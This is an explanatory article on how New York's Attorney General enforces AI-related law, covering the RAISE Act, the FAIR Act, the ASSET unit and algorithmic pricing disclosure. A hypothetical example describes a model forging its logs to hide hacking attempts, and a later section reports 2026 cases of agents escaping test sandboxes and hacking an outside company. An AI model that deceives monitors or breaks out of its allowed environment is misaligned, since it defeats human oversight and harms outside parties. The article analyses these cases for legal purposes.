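# New York Attorney General Letitia James and the enforcement of AI law

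## The Attorney General's powers and the office's AI unit

Letitia James is the Attorney General (AG) of New York, the elected official who brings civil cases on behalf of the people of the state. James, a Democrat, first won the office in 2018. New York has since passed several laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and the AG takes companies to court under them. The most ambitious is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and makes developers of the most powerful AI models disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Other laws cover prices set by algorithms, companion chatbots, and faked intimate images. The AG's much older powers over business fraud also apply to AI, though they don't mention it.

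Section 63 of the state's Executive Law makes the AG the lawyer for state government (New York State Senate, *General duties*, 2025). The AG prosecutes and defends cases in which the state has an interest and runs the legal business of its departments. The same section lets the AG act against private companies that break the law. Local district attorneys prosecute most crimes, though the AG can do so in certain situations, some of which require a request from the governor. AI enforcement is mostly civil, and civil cases can require companies to pay money or obey court orders but don't lead to prison sentences.

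The legislature writes the statutes. The governor signs or vetoes them and runs the state's agencies, but cannot dismiss the AG, who answers to voters. Regulators supervise industries day to day. The New York Department of Financial Services regulates large AI developers and, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, issues rules, sets standards and charges fees. Its DIGIT office registers the developers and receives their incident reports, while the AG sues over violations, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). With few exceptions, the AG does not write rules or issue licenses. To change what a company does, the AG has to convince a judge that the company broke a law, or convince the company that a judge would find that it did.

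James will still be in office when the RAISE Act takes effect. She won a third term on 3 November 2026, defeating the Republican Saritha Komatireddy, a former federal prosecutor (WAMC, *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term*, 2026). Mullick (2026), in *Saritha Komatireddy concedes defeat in New York attorney general race*, gave an unofficial count of 60.2% to 39.8% with 86% of the votes in, and reported that Komatireddy campaigned on public safety and bail reform, and James on consumer protection, civil rights and lawsuits against the Trump administration. AI hardly figured in the campaign, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think about AI enforcement.

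### How a civil case runs

Cases often start outside the office. New Yorkers can file consumer complaints, and the office has encouraged industry employees to report unsafe practices through its whistleblower process, according to FingerLakes1's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). Sometimes the company itself provides the first lead, because a business that suffers a data breach must notify the AG. This applies even to businesses that don't have to send residents a separate notice, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Expands the Data Breach Umbrella*.

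The AG can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, before suing, though a company that objects can ask a court to quash it. In cases under section 63(12), the general business-fraud power, the AG can still issue subpoenas after filing a lawsuit, so the office can keep collecting evidence during the case.

Before suing under the state's main consumer-protection law, section 349 of the General Business Law, the AG must warn the company by certified mail and give it ten calendar days to explain why it should not be sued. The AG can skip this step when seeking preliminary relief (an early court order that holds while the case goes on) if the AG finds that a warning would not be in the public interest. Section 63(12) separately requires five days' notice.

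The company may prefer to settle. One form of settlement is an "assurance of discontinuance", a promise to stop the practice, which can include paying the office's costs. If the company later breaks the promise, evidence of the breach is prima facie proof that it violated the underlying law under section 63, as published by the New York State Senate. The AG then wins unless the company can rebut that proof. A settlement generally cannot give the AG's office control over how the state spends the money, although it can send restitution to identifiable victims.

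If there is no settlement, the AG sues, usually in the state Supreme Court, which in New York is a trial court. The AG can ask for an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), restitution (returning money to the people who lost it) and, under some statutes, a civil penalty, which the company pays to the state.

An enforcement case can take years. In *People v TEI* (2016), which concerned the business once called Trump University, an AG who served before James opened an investigation in early 2011, sent a subpoena that May and sued in August 2013. An appeals court was still ruling on the case in March 2016. AI companies replace their models far faster than that, so a slow case could end with an injunction against a product that no longer exists. The AG's main way to address this problem is to seek preliminary relief.

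### Old statutes that reach AI without naming it

Section 63(12) lets the attorney general act against anyone who commits "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business, or shows persistent fraud or illegality. Allen and Vacco (2024), in *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)*, date it to 1956 and note that it became famous through James's case against Donald Trump. (Dennis Vacco was attorney general in the 1990s.) They add that the office has recently used it against nursing homes, debt-relief companies and businesses with little or no consumer contact. The law defines fraud broadly, covering concealment, false promises and unconscionable contract terms as well as outright lies.

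The word "repeated" limits the AG's power under section 63(12). In Counsel Stack's *State v Mohawk Arms Inc* (1975), the court dismissed the case because the AG's papers described only a single transaction, over a German helmet. An AI product with thousands of users would rarely raise that difficulty, because the statute counts conduct as repeated if it affects more than one person. The section does not restrict "illegal" to a list of laws, so a company that keeps breaking some other statute can face a section 63(12) case as well. The section provides for injunctions, restitution and damages but not civil penalties, so an AG who wants a penalty has to add a claim under another law.

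That other law is often section 349, which dates from 1970 and originally banned only deceptive practices. If a firm advertises a symptom-checking chatbot as "reviewed by doctors" when no doctor has looked at it, the original wording clearly covers this because the claim is false. It doesn't matter that the product is an AI. The AG can also sue when a company is about to begin a deceptive practice.

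Each violation of section 349 carries a penalty of up to $5,000 under section 350-d of the same law (New York State Senate, *Civil penalty*, 2023). Section 350-d does not define a single violation, so the maximum total depends mostly on how a court counts them. If an AI company misled 10,000 subscribers with one advertising campaign, the maximum would be $50 million if the court counted each subscriber and $5,000 if it counted the campaign once.

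Section 349 also gives a company a complete defence if federal rules or statutes govern the practice and the company complies with them. The defence is of little use for AI products that no federal rules cover, but it would become much more useful if Congress or a federal agency wrote such rules.

The SHIELD Act, New York's data-security law, applies to AI companies as it does to anyone else who holds personal records. The New York State Senate's *Data security protections* requires any business with computerized "private information" about a New York resident to keep reasonable safeguards. The section describes a program that would comply: someone in charge of security, risk assessments, contracts that bind service providers, defences against attack, regular testing, and disposal of data the business no longer needs. Small businesses may scale this down. Failure to comply counts as a violation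 of section 349 and carries the section 350-d penalty, but the section gives private individuals no right to sue.

The SHIELD Act has two gaps when applied to AI. Its definition of "private information" centers on data such as Social Security numbers and account credentials, so it does not automatically include everything a person confides to a chatbot. The act also requires only reasonable care, so a leak alone does not prove a violation.

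### What the FAIR Business Practices Act added

Until 2026, section 349 covered companies that deceived people, but not those that treated them badly in other ways. According to National Law Review, 41 other states' laws went beyond deception. James asked the legislature to close this gap, and it passed the Fostering Affordability and Integrity through Reasonable (FAIR) Business Practices Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act*, and it took effect on 17 February 2026.

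The act added "unfair" and "abusive" practices to section 349. The New York State Senate's *Fostering affordability and integrity through reasonable (FAIR) business practices act* (2025) defines a practice as abusive if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand a product's terms, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of a person's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act for them. The act also states that the AG can sue businesses outside New York that trade in the state, which matters because many AI developers are in California.

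Hochul signed the act on condition that the legislature would later narrow it. The legislature did so in a second bill, S8811, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8811* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed injury to businesses and non-profits as grounds for an unfairness case and tied "substantial injury" to its meaning in the Federal Trade Commission Act alone. It also repealed a clause that had freed the AG from the courts' requirement to show that a practice was "consumer-oriented", and lengthened the warning period from five business days to ten calendar days, in practice about three days more. S8811 took effect as of the same date as the original act, so there is no period to which the broader version applies.

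Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* concludes that the AG's authority has grown significantly even after the cuts, and predicts considerable enforcement. Individuals can sue only over deception, which leaves unfair and abusive practices to the AG.

A practice is now unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test could apply to a hypothetical AI agent that books travel with a customer's stored credit card and sometimes buys non-refundable tickets without asking.

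- **Substantial injury.** A lost fare is a plain financial loss. If 40,000 customers lose $150 each, the total is $6 million.
- **Reasonably avoidable.** This is where the lawyers would fight. If the app asks for confirmation by default and customers switch that off, they could have avoided the loss. If the setting sits four menus deep, or the agent ignores it, they could not.
- **Outweighing benefits.** The company would point to convenience and to cheap fares that vanish within minutes. The AG would answer that a confirmation button costs almost nothing and preserves most of the benefit.

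On those facts, the AG has a good case if the setting was hidden and a poor one if it was obvious. If the company had instead promised that the agent never buys without approval, the AG could allege deception and skip the test. If the agent steered customers toward hotels that paid it a secret commission, the reliance part of the "abusive" definition would fit better.

The example also shows the effect of S8811. If the agent makes thousands of phantom reservations and small hotels lose money on them, those losses no longer count towards unfairness, as they would have under the original act. The AG would have to rely on section 63(12) instead, which has no consumer-oriented limit but requires fraud or illegality.

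The main complaint about the new standard is that it is vague. Venable's *New York Broadens Attorney General Authority and Embraces Enforcement-Driven Regulation* (2025) argues that the standard relies less on detailed rules and more on the enforcer's evolving judgment of what is fair. That is a reasonable concern for a company launching a new kind of product. The standard's link to federal law helps somewhat because companies can consult decades of federal practice, though little of that practice concerns AI agents.

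### The ASSET Unit

James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026, about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit. FingerLakes1 reports that the unit is part of that division and works closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, provide technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office and draft policy proposals.

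The office's interest in AI predates the unit. Nelson Mullins' *New York's FAIR Act Set to Expand Consumer Protection* noted that the AG had hired lawyers from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and had signalled tougher enforcement against AI-based schemes.

Besides the RAISE Act, the unit's list of laws includes the data-security and deception statutes, existing rules for chatbots and intimate images, and a law on chatbot features for children that takes effect in June 2027. It also includes the Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act, which requires advertisers to disclose when they use AI in place of human performers.

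How much the unit can do with that list depends on its size, but no staffing or budget figure has been found. EconoTimes reported only that hiring was under way. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) cites a survey of state technology officials in which 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials manage governments' own use of AI, so the survey is only a loose guide to an enforcement team. If the unit has only a handful of lawyers, it could not police frontier developers, chatbots, deepfakes and data breaches at once, and Phillips would have to choose which to pursue.

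One objection to the unit is that its remit extends state power over speech and privacy. Much of what it will police is language, including chatbots' replies to users, the content of advertisements, and developers' published statements about their own safety. A subpoena to a chatbot company could also cover what users typed in private, and section 63(12) contains no special rule for such records.

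The office says the unit protects privacy. James said that new technologies "should never come at the expense of New Yorkers' safety and privacy". The office has also warned about scammers who use AI-generated celebrities to sell fake investments.

The free-speech objection is stronger against particular statutes than against the unit, because James can reorganize the office but cannot create a new offence. Fraud cases are the least open to this challenge, since the US Constitution gives misleading advertising little protection. Rules about what a chatbot may say to a child are easier to challenge. The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a team with more technical skill will probably ask companies for more data, and neither StateScoop nor FingerLakes1 reports any commitment from the office on how it would handle users' conversations.

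## Enforcing the RAISE Act

Many summaries of the RAISE Act describe a version that will never take effect. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the original bill, which the legislature passed in 2025. Governor Hochul proposed amendments, which City & State (2025) called "a complete rewrite", largely to match a California law. Legislators objected and won some concessions. She signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would replace most of it, and signed the replacement, S8828, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

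The original bill banned companies from releasing unsafe models. The final law only requires them to give a warning in their safety plans, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*. The AG can therefore sue under the act over a dangerous model only if the company also failed to disclose something, misled people about the danger or broke its own safety rules.

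### Who must do what

The New York State Senate's text of S8828 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run of that size, and a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The act applies to models that operate even partly in New York, so it covers a California company whose chatbot New Yorkers use.

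Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to DIGIT, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

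Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes in detail how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, outside testing and the developer's internal use of its own models. Every three months, or on another schedule DIGIT agrees to, the developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that internal use.

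### The four grounds for a lawsuit

Section 1427, which the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets out, lets the AG seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document, or produces one that does not comply;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about how it follows its framework;
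- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- breaks its own framework.

A company has a defence against the claim about statements if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Because good faith alone isn't enough, a company could still lose if its executive honestly believed that a model had passed its safety tests but never checked the results.

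Holding companies to their own frameworks can encourage vagueness, because a breach is easier to prove when a company has described its precautions precisely. A cautious lawyer would advise writing "we consider outside testing where appropriate" instead of "two outside firms test every model". The AG could respond that the vaguer framework does not describe the company's practices "in detail", as the act requires, and sue over that failure instead. Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

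Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The 2025 version allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), which still shows the old text.

These penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion and trains a frontier model but has only $300 million in revenue. It must still report a critical safety incident, but the AG cannot seek a penalty under section 1427 if it doesn't. If its revenue jumps to $2 billion in 2027, it does not become a large frontier developer until 2028. The act also gives private individuals no right to sue, though it does not affect claims they have under other laws.

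### Can the AG stop a company, or only fine it?

Section 1427 provides for civil penalties but does not mention injunctions. The 2025 version expressly allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief", but S8828 removed those words. Other New York statutes explicitly provide for injunctions. One, in the New York State Senate's *Enforcement*, lets the AG sue "to enjoin the violation". Another, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 863*, treats repeated violations as persistent illegality under section 63(12) of the Executive Law. A developer could argue that the legislature knew how to authorize injunctions and deliberately left them out of section 1427.

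The AG could reply with section 1424, under which the act does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Section 63(12) is an existing law that allows injunctions against repeated illegal acts in business. On this reading, a company that keeps violating the RAISE Act is acting illegally, and a judge can order it to stop. The same argument might let the AG obtain injunctions against smaller developers, since section 63(12) has no revenue threshold.

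This seems the better reading of the text, but no court has tested it. An injunction would normally order a company to file a report or correct a statement. It could stop a release if the company had promised in its framework not to release models above a certain level of risk, because the judge would be enforcing that promise.

### How the AG would find out

A developer must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one did. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

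None of these reports goes to the AG automatically. DIGIT "shall consider" passing reports to the AG's office "as appropriate", and may weigh trade secrets and national security when deciding. The state's freedom-of-information law does not cover the reports. DIGIT's annual public report, due from January 2028, will contain only anonymized, combined information about incidents. If DIGIT kept a report to itself, James might never learn of it. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that DIGIT share reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Unless James's office were also included, other states could receive reports that she had not seen.

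On 21 September 2026, James joined Hochul and the RAISE Act's sponsors at a press conference in Manhattan, where Hochul named the technology lawyer Marc Gilman as DIGIT's deputy director and first full-time employee. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Gilman would oversee the act's rollout.

DIGIT is less helpful when a company hides an incident. The public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) noted, but DIGIT does not have to review those reports. The AG's staff can also compare a company's published documents. If a framework promises outside testing and the transparency report for a new model lists no outside testers, the AG has reason to question the company. Companies can redact these documents to protect trade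 secrets or security, but they must keep the redacted material for five years, so the AG can subpoena it.

Employees may be the best source of information about violations. In September 2026 James issued an alert asking AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through the office's whistleblower portal, where they can stay anonymous. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that the alert named no company or investigation. The alert said that the office had helped draft the RAISE Act and could also act under the SHIELD Act and federal laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. Workers can therefore report conduct that breaks those other laws before the RAISE Act takes effect in January. But the final RAISE Act has no section protecting them from retaliation, so they would have to rely on other employment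 laws.

### Registration and DIGIT's own fines

DIGIT can impose one kind of penalty without the AG. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. They must renew it at least every two years and pay a share of DIGIT's costs. EconoTimes reported that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that the deadline is 1 January 2027.

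The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for a company that doesn't file or doesn't correct false information. DIGIT can also collect any unpaid share of its costs. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue even for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The AG might argue that an unfiled statement is also a missing document under section 1427, which would add a penalty of up to $1 million. The act supports that argument by making DIGIT's penalties additional to any others, but a company could reply that section 1427 covers documents it must "publish or transmit", not ones it must file.

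### A worked example

A fictional developer has $20 billion in annual revenue. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers confirm that a model doing routine work inside the company has been forging its activity logs to hide repeated attempts to break into a power company's network. Nobody was testing the model for deception, and the engineers conclude that the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack has risen materially.

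The company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March to report the incident to DIGIT, but does not do so. On 20 March it releases another model with a transparency report claiming that none of its models has ever evaded monitoring. In May an employee tells the AG's office what happened.

James could sue over both the missing report and the false statement. If the court treats the statement as a "subsequent" violation, the maximum penalty is $4 million, with $1 million for the report and $3 million for the statement. But the act doesn't define "subsequent," and the company would argue that the higher cap applies only after a court has found a first violation, which would reduce the maximum to $2 million. If the company had also promised in its framework to shut down any model that tampered with its logs, and left this one running, a third violation could raise the $4 million maximum to $7 million.

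The company earns about $2.3 million an hour, so $4 million is less than two hours' revenue. Under the 2025 caps, the same two violations could have cost $40 million, or about 18 hours' revenue.

The company might say that whoever wrote the transparency report did not know about the forged logs. That would help only if it was reasonable for the writer not to ask the engineers who monitor the models. The good-faith defence does not apply to the missing incident report, so the company would probably argue that the event was not a critical safety incident.

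### Would the 2026 break-outs have counted?

That argument could succeed more often than one might expect, because the act recognizes only four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
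3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

In several cases in 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and entered other organizations' computer systems. Narayan describes one from July, in which OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked an outside company.

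The act was not yet in force. If it had been, this case would not have met the first or third definition without an injury, and neither Narayan nor Spangler reports any. The second definition would require harm on the scale of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the reported harm was far smaller.

The remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They clearly got around its controls, but exploiting a hole in a test environment is not the same as deceiving the people who built it. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agents disguised their messages to keep OpenAI from noticing. The exception for tests might not apply, since the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. Even then, OpenAI would have to report the episode only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents involving its Claude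 models but said it found no attempt at concealment, so those probably fall outside the definition.

On the known facts, none of the break-outs was clearly reportable, though the July case comes closest. The 2025 version would have covered them more easily. According to the law firm Jones Walker, its list of safety incidents included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", which seems to closely match agents escaping from a sealed test environment. DIGIT could narrow this gap, because the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

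Frameworks must explain how a company manages the risk of its models circumventing oversight during internal use. If a company had promised to keep such tests offline and then connected one to the internet, James could also sue over the broken promise, even if the break-out was not reportable.

### Too weak or too intrusive?

The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King called the financial stakes of an AG lawsuit "modest", which understates how little they would matter to the richest developers. A lawsuit could still hurt a developer, since a public complaint accusing it of lying about catastrophic risk would alarm customers and investors. But the AG would first have to find out about the violation and be willing to spend months or years on a case worth a few million dollars.

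Hochul has moved closer to the critics who wanted a tougher law. At the September press conference she raised the possibility of an AI "kill switch", which would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. In late November she said AI regulation would be a key topic in her next annual address to the legislature (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

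The White House thinks states already have too much power over AI. One official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation, and that the most restrictive states should not set national policy. The worry has some basis because a developer usually sells the same model across the country, so an attorney general elected by New Yorkers could influence what the company discloses to everyone.

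New York's law doesn't conflict much with California's at present. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, so a company can mostly write one set of documents for both. Registration and DIGIT's power to make new rules are more likely sources of conflict, and the argument that state laws form a patchwork would get stronger if DIGIT used that power heavily.

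### The federal threat

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could end RAISE Act enforcement. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against blocking state AI laws. President Trump then asked Congress to put a similar measure in the annual defense bill, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

James helped lead the opposition to the proposed ban on state AI laws. She and the attorneys general of North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire organized a bipartisan letter to Congress, according to NC Political News' *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban on State*. The coalition argued that state laws were people's main defense against harmful uses of AI because Congress had passed no comprehensive protections. Congress left the ban out of the defense bill. The letter may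 have helped, but the proposal was already in trouble, having just lost 99–1.

Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and announced an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to convince a court that the RAISE Act violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. If the court struck down only part of the act, a severability clause would keep the rest in force.

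Congress could do more damage to the act than the task force could, because it can preempt state law directly. How much power James would lose depends on the wording of the federal law. A ban on state laws written specifically for AI would block the RAISE Act but might leave her general fraud powers intact. A federal bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in July 2026 would instead require developers to be able to shut their systems down. That requirement could coexist with New York's reporting rules unless the bill also preempted them.

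Under the act, DIGIT may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, as long as they send DIGIT copies of their reports. Hochul did not think the administration was close to offering such a standard. In WLEA's *Hochul Issues A Statement, With A Warning About A.I* (2026), published on 9 September, she said its proposed frameworks lacked transparency, public incident reporting and accountability.

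Spangler's report later that month mentioned no federal lawsuit against the RAISE Act, and the state kept preparing to enforce it. If the task force sues, James will probably have to defend the act in court before using it against a developer.

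## Algorithmic pricing

James had to defend the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act in court before she could enforce it. The act, section 349-a of the General Business Law, requires sellers to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It has been in force since 10 November 2025. James now wants to replace it with a ban. The legislature has passed the ban, but Governor Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it at the start of December 2026.

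### How a seller turns data into a price

Personalized algorithmic pricing can show two people different prices at the same moment because the seller knows different things about them. With other dynamic pricing, such as a hotel raising its rates for a holiday weekend, everyone can see the same price at a given time. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, describes companies analysing personal data to find the most that each person would pay, then charging that amount. The data can include a shopper's location, income or inferred household size, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

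Suppose a shop can sell headphones at $60 or $80. Its algorithm uses browsing and purchase records to estimate that Ana has a 50% chance of buying at $60 and a 40% chance at $80. The higher price brings in more on average ($32 against $30), so Ana sees $80. Ben looks more price-sensitive, with an 80% chance of buying at $60 and a 40% chance at $80. The lower price brings in more from him on average ($48 against $32), so he sees $60. Neither can tell from their own screen that the other got a different price.

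### What the disclosure act requires

The act applies to any person or business that is based or does business in New York and shows a New York consumer a price set with that consumer's data. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* defines personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device, whether or not it is sensitive. The algorithm can also be simple. A rule that adds 5% for customers who bought something last week could fall under the act.

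The seller must display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" on or near the price. By March 2026, the lawyers Neuburger and Mollod (2026) were suggesting that readers might have noticed the message in food delivery apps. The wording is the same for a discount and a surcharge, and it doesn't reveal which data the seller used. Ana and Ben would see the same label, though only Ana has a reason to shop elsewhere.

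The act exempts insurers, many financial institutions, and prices offered to existing subscribers below their contract price. Ride-hailing companies can use a passenger's location without a label if they use it only to calculate the fare from distance and time. The act does not cover purchases for a business.

Before going to court, the AG must send the company a cease-and-desist letter that lists the violations, explains how to fix them and sets a deadline. The act sets no minimum time for the company to comply. If the violations continue after the deadline, the AG can ask a judge for an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The AG doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed to get the injunction. A company could therefore leave out the labels until the AG noticed, add them by the deadline and pay nothing under this act. The AG might still sue under section 349,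 the general deception law, because the act doesn't remove liability under other laws.

As under section 349, the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose a grocery app misses its deadline and then shows 10,000 New Yorkers unlabelled personalized prices for 20 products, and each customer sees each price five times. The maximum penalty would be:

- $20,000 if the court counts products;
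- $10 million if it counts customers;
- $1 billion if it counts every price shown.

The act doesn't say which is right, and the question appears to be open, since the court case over the act was about free speech and involved no violations to count. A billion-dollar penalty is very unlikely because $1,000 is a maximum and a judge can set a far lower amount. But the uncertainty probably helps James in settlement talks, since a company can't rule out a large penalty.

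### The retailers' free-speech case

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued James in federal court before the act took effect. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) argued that retailers use algorithms to save customers money, drawing on purchase histories, shopping carts, zip codes and other information customers voluntarily share. It called the label "misleading and ominous" and argued that the state was violating the First Amendment by forcing retailers to scare customers away from good deals.

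James moved to dismiss the case. The main point in the state's favour was that a seller has to display the sentence only when it is true. The federation supported that point when it acknowledged that its members' pricing algorithms analyse data and publish prices based on "consumer inputs", according to passages from the ruling published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). It relied instead on decisions from another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to argue that a literally true statement can still mislead.

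Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for James in October 2025, applying a test from the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*. The test lets a state require factual disclosures in commerce if they are not unduly burdensome and are reasonably related to preventing consumer deception. Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Survives First Amendment Challenge* reports that the judge found the label accurate and not misleading. He considered it irrelevant that a retailer would rather say something else, and found that the label did not make retailers take sides in a public debate.

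Retailers reasonably worry that the label will make customers think the algorithm raised the price when it actually gave them a discount, but the act doesn't stop retailers from adding an explanation. A shop could put "you saved $5 as a returning customer" beside the label. That would take up space on a phone screen, but it would correct the false impression.

Rakoff dismissed the case with prejudice, so the federation cannot file it again. Enforcement had been on hold until then, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York*. The federation gave notice of appeal by the end of the month, according to MLex's *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling* (2025). The National Retail Federation filed its *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) with the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, on 7 January, and the New York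 Attorney General filed the *Brief for Appellee* (2026) on 10 February. EPIC filed a brief supporting the state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supported the retailers, and its case page, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025), lists the appeal as pending.

Rakoff's ruling may not settle the question, even in his own court. Devlin (2026) wrote in October that a recent decision from the same federal district had set up a First Amendment test for personalized-pricing laws.

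### The Instacart inquiry

On 5 November 2025, days before the act took effect, James issued a consumer alert asking New Yorkers to report personalized prices that lacked the label. Regulatory Oversight's *New York Begins Enforcing Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act* (2025) reports that the alert included a link for complaints. Asking for complaints is a sensible way to find obvious cases, such as when two people compare prices on their phones, but it works less well for shoppers who never see anyone else's price.

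Research by Consumer Reports and other nonprofits drew attention to the grocery-delivery platform Instacart, the first company James publicly questioned. They had tested its prices in four US cities and found that it showed shoppers different prices for the same groceries from the same store. The average difference for the same grocery list was 7%, according to Insurance Journal's *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests* (2026). In December 2025 Instacart said it had stopped its price experiments, including those on Eversight, its AI pricing platform. It later told Consumer Reports (2025) that it would continue to allow tests of discounts and promotions.

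James wrote to Instacart on 8 January 2026. She asked for its pricing agreements with retailers and with food and drink brands, and for information about tests through Eversight and its Caper Cart software, according to *New York Attorney General Requests Instacart Share Information on Price Testing*. She also asked for the screens where customers would see any disclosure. Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document "Price Experiments"* (2026) gives the deadline as 29 January. James said Instacart's existing disclosures were "buried on a page only accessible by clicking on fine print text".

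The letter demanded information and opened an inquiry. Accounts of it do not mention the formal cease-and-desist letter that the act requires before a lawsuit.

Instacart denied using dynamic or personalized pricing and expected to respond to James, according to The Gentle Light's *New York Attorney General Demands Instacart Share Information on Price Testing*, a news summary. That denial could be a good defence. The study showed that people paid different prices, but the act applies only if an algorithm used their personal data to set those prices. If Instacart assigned shoppers to price groups at random, it could argue that their personal data did not affect the price.

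James could answer that keeping a shopper in the same group requires an account or device number, which the act counts as personal data. This argument fits the act's wording but stretches its purpose, since the number contains no information about what the shopper was willing to pay. Her case would be much stronger if the records she requested showed that Instacart had used purchase histories or neighbourhoods to choose the groups. It is unclear whether the inquiry has ended or, if so, how.

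### From a label to a ban

On 16 March 2026, James endorsed two bills called the One Fair Price Package. She said that surveillance pricing, the package's name for personalized algorithmic pricing, was "not innovation, it's exploitation", according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Attorney General Endorses Ban on Prices Set by Algorithm* (2026). A label can warn Ana about this kind of pricing, but she still pays $80 unless she finds another shop, and she may not find a better price if every shop personalizes its prices. With a ban, she would not have to look for a shop that doesn't.

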